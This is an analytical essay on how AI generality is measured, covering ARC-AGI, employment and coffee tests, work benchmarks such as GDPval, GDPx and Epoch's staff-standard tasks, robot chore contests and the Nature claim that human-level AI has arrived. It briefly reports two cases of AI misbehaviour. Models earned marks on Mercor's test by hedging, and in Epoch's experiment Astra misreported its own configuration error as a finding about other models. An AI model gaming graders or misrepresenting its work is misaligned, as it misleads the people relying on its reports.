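People in AI have complained for decades that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck noticed that each time a computer learned to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't really thinking. In 2019 Chollet replied that the critics had a point, because people were wrongly crediting the program with the intelligence its designers had shown in working out how to build it.

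That reply is harder to apply to Astra, because Chollet's foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure learning itself. While developing the games, ARC Prize wrote that we could declare that AGI had arrived when a system matched human learning efficiency. Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose rapidly, and by the benchmark's measure Astra learned the games more efficiently than people.

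ARC Prize still defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no set of 135 games could establish that a system has this ability. ARC Prize warned in its technical report that the gap between people and machines would keep changing and require new tests. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the foundation had already started work on a fourth version when it launched the third, and expected to declare AGI only when it could find no more gaps to test.

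This makes the series better at showing that a system isn't general than at showing that it is. A perfect score shows only that a system no longer has the weakness revealed by scores under 1 per cent. The designers also look only for tasks that people find easier than machines do, and they might go on finding them long after machines had become more versatile than people overall.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require a new idea instead of a known one. The human baseline may be difficult to set, because far fewer people can invent something than can learn it. If the tasks are too hard for ordinary people, a machine could fail the test and still be as versatile as the vet.

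## Tests that use paid work and everyday tasks

Another way to compare a machine with the vet is to give the machine real work. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an *employment test* to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his rule that AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The share of those jobs that machines could do would measure progress. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner.

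A set of specialist systems, one for each job, could pass this test, but Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

Two years later, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in PC World that robots would never be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the *coffee test* that this prediction inspired.

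Any current chatbot can explain how to make coffee, but the robot in the coffee test also has to find the coffee, work out how to use an unfamiliar machine, notice that the water tank is empty and fill it without spilling. Nobody tells it in advance which of these problems it will meet. The employment test also requires the system to do the whole job, all day, with few mistakes. Answering 70 per cent of the questions correctly is usually enough to pass an exam, but a receptionist who sent 30 per cent of visitors to the wrong room would soon lose the job.

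Exams also leave out abilities that their designers can take for granted in people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that human tests can mislead when given to machines, because people developed them to compare people or judge a person's fitness for something. No veterinary exam checks whether candidates can tell a table from its reflection, but one language model confused the two while steering a robot.

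### Scores for work on a computer

In the autumn of 2026, the leading models scored about 73 per cent on one test of computer-based work and 12 per cent on another. The tests use different tasks and have different criteria for success.

The higher figure comes from OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 72.9 per cent, almost level with GPT-6 Astra's 72.6. Nearly every desk job involves operating software, but a job such as accounting takes more than knowing how to use a spreadsheet program.

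GDPval comes closer to testing whole jobs. OpenAI developed it with people who work in the industries it covers. According to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine major industries, and 220 of the tasks are public. Models have to produce the kinds of documents, slides and spreadsheets that professionals make. In Artificial Analysis's version, a grader compares two pieces of work without knowing which model made which, and the results give each model a rating like a chess player's. The ratings measure whose work graders prefer, so a model could win every comparison and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept.

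OpenAI has since made a second version with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is clear progress, but a client would also need to know the actual scores, because a rise from 40 to 46 per cent would matter in a very different way from a rise from 90 to 96.

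The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks GDPval samples the wrong work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports the firm's other complaints. Each GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs, whereas much of the effort in a real job is spent finding things out. Human experts also agreed with one another on only 71 per cent of verdicts in one set of tasks, so a single verdict is weak evidence, though averaging over many tasks helps.

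SemiAnalysis's own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. In one task, a fund is buying about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. When SemiAnalysis released the test on 2 November, the best model scored 12 per cent, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues later ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering.

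GDPx is useful for measuring how well the strongest models do hard, valuable work, but it is a poor measure of generality because its designers deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, and the score doesn't distinguish tasks a model can't do from tasks its developer has blocked.

Grading rules affect the scores too. In July 2026, Mercor (2026) found that models were gaining marks on its test of professional work by hedging their answers. A report that offers three possible figures is more likely to contain the right one, but a client needs to know which to use. Mercor changed the test to give no credit for noncommittal answers, and the rankings shifted, although Fable 5.1 stayed first with 68.6 per cent. One test of legal work is stricter. On its main measure, a submission with a serious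 factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero however good the rest is.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI set a higher standard by giving models work that its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. For each task, staff listed what they would expect of a colleague's work, and the score is the share of those requirements that the model meets. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

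In the October 2026 results, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

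A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score roughly the same on an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

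A model that scores 82 per cent hasn't necessarily done 82 per cent of the job. A report that meets 18 of its 20 requirements is useless if the two it misses are that the data is right and that the conclusion follows from the data. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may be earning the easier marks.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the headline result. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing every task on the test, however many they have learned to do.

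Epoch's employees are also a demanding comparison. They were selected for their jobs and know what the organisation likes, so most adults would fail on the same tasks. Two Claude models did match a contractor's analysis of a data centre. Hong's result is therefore strong evidence that current models can't replace an Epoch researcher, but it only weakly suggests that they are less versatile than an ordinary person.

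OpenAI has measured similar unevenness in its own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring a model's training to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

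The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent and GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent, although GPT-5 scored 57 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain measure. Nearly half of the failures involved work below professional quality, and over a third involved incomplete or malformed files. These scores date from autumn 2025, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap between test scores and performance on paid work.

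### Easy questions and long jobs

Models that do well on expert problems can still fail on easy ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models' vision, using 2,876 questions that ordinary people can reliably answer by looking. The researchers designed the questions to be hard for a model to answer from general knowledge or the wording alone. They test skills such as reading text in an image and following a moving object, which the vet uses when she reads a dial or watches a swinging load.

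As with robots, even a low error rate can ruin a long job. Suppose a job has 50 steps, a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

so the model fails nearly two times in three. At 99.8 per cent per step, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. A short test could easily miss the difference between 98 and 99.8 per cent, but it decides whether anyone can rely on the model for the whole job.

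Mistakes in real jobs are often related, and a good worker catches some of them. If the model corrected half of its errors, its chance of finishing would rise to 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. To do that, it would need to judge its own work well, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

An unreliable model is therefore useful for fewer jobs, even if it can do every step of the others. For example, it might calculate the right dose for one dog but still be unsafe to leave in charge of a clinic's prescriptions for a month.

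Some testers measure consistency directly. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that requires models to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports. If Astra always failed on the other questions, its average on a single attempt would also be 62.5 per cent. If it got each of them right four times out of five, its average would be 92.5 per cent. A user could learn to avoid questions that Astra always gets wrong, but if it failed only occasionally, she would have to check every answer.

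### Chores for robots

Sporting records are a poor guide to how useful robots are for physical work. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, two robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's record and then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. The previous year's games disappointed the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thinks people really want robots that do chores.

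In September 2025, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* proposed 15 chores in five events for general-purpose robots. A robot had to do each chore without human control and take no more than ten times as long as Holson did. The table shows which chores robots had done by the time he set a harder list a few months later.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done | Self-closing push door: not done | Self-closing pull door: done |
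| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang up a dress shirt: not done |
| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done, but not one-handed |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: done | Use a dog poop bag: done | Peel an orange: only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

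Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, did most of them with an earlier model. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15. That total seems to include the orange, which the company doesn't count because using a tool broke the rules. With the dress shirt, the obstacle was the robot's body, since its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robot had no such sense, but its model learned to judge force from a camera near the gripper, which showed how much the knife bent and the bread squashed. This weakens Brooks's argument that robots need touch for delicate work, at least where the robot can see what it is handling. A camera would help much less with a task like feeling for a calf's leg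 inside a cow.

The successes also depended on training for each task. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks needed under nine hours of new recordings. A comparison model trained on pictures and text, but with no earlier robot training, never completed any task, even after training on the new recordings. This is good evidence that training on other physical tasks helps with new ones.

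One successful video was enough to win a medal, but the company's robots succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts on average. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He said each step towards coping with such changes seems to take ten times as much data. Even so, he now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

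Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a Chinese company's robot has since peeled an orange, unlocked a door and turned a sock inside out, faster than Physical Intelligence's robot and with less training data. Holson's harder list, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes separating an egg yolk, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and finding page 67 of a paperback while holding it. He thinks robots now have the dexterity of a three-year-old and "the patience of a computer".

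Wozniak's prediction has held up so far. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics in Australia, wrote in August 2026 that a humanoid able to make a cup of tea in your own kitchen was still science fiction. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, up from Fable 5.1's 27.6 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But RoboDojo uses a simulated two-armed robot that doesn't have to move around an unfamiliar house.

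### The argument that human-level AI has arrived

Some researchers think a system can be generally intelligent without passing tests like these. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. No single person can do everything that humans collectively can, yet we still consider individual people generally intelligent. They think it would be inconsistent to withhold the term from a machine because it fails at some things. Language models can already handle a wider range of subjects than any one person, so they qualify by this standard.

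The argument works well against Hassabis's definition, which nobody could meet. It also holds up against most of the results on paid work, since the vet couldn't do an Epoch researcher's job tomorrow and would probably score zero on chip design.

One reply is that she could learn. People who can't do a job can often become good at it after a few years of training, and Chollet thinks intelligence is this ability to acquire skills. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this reply because they show that a model can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person. But a model with frozen parameters doesn't build up skill over months on the job as a trainee does. Anyone who defines general intelligence by what a system can learn therefore has a good reason to reject the *Nature* article's conclusion.

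Another reply is that people and models have different kinds of gaps. An accountant who knows nothing about chip design can still do all of an accountant's job. A model may know a lot about both accounting and chip design and still be unable to finish a typical job in either without supervision. Its gaps are spread through all its work, so they are harder to avoid by giving it a different job.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who has tested many of these models, takes a position between the two sides. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By that definition, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or *jagged AGI*. He asked it to turn a small keyboard into a games console, and he knew of no public instructions for doing this. It read the code of the keyboard's apps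 and wrote six working games on its first try. Mollick still finds that it falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, though he says simple errors are no longer the problem. However, the results of *HumanSightBench* suggest that models still make simple errors with pictures.

Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he acknowledges that it excludes most jobs. The *Nature* argument is also about cognitive ability and doesn't require a machine to have a body. Both positions are consistent, but they cover only part of Nilsson's test. A model could meet either standard and do the work of the programmer and the financial examiner on his list but still be unable to clean a hotel room.
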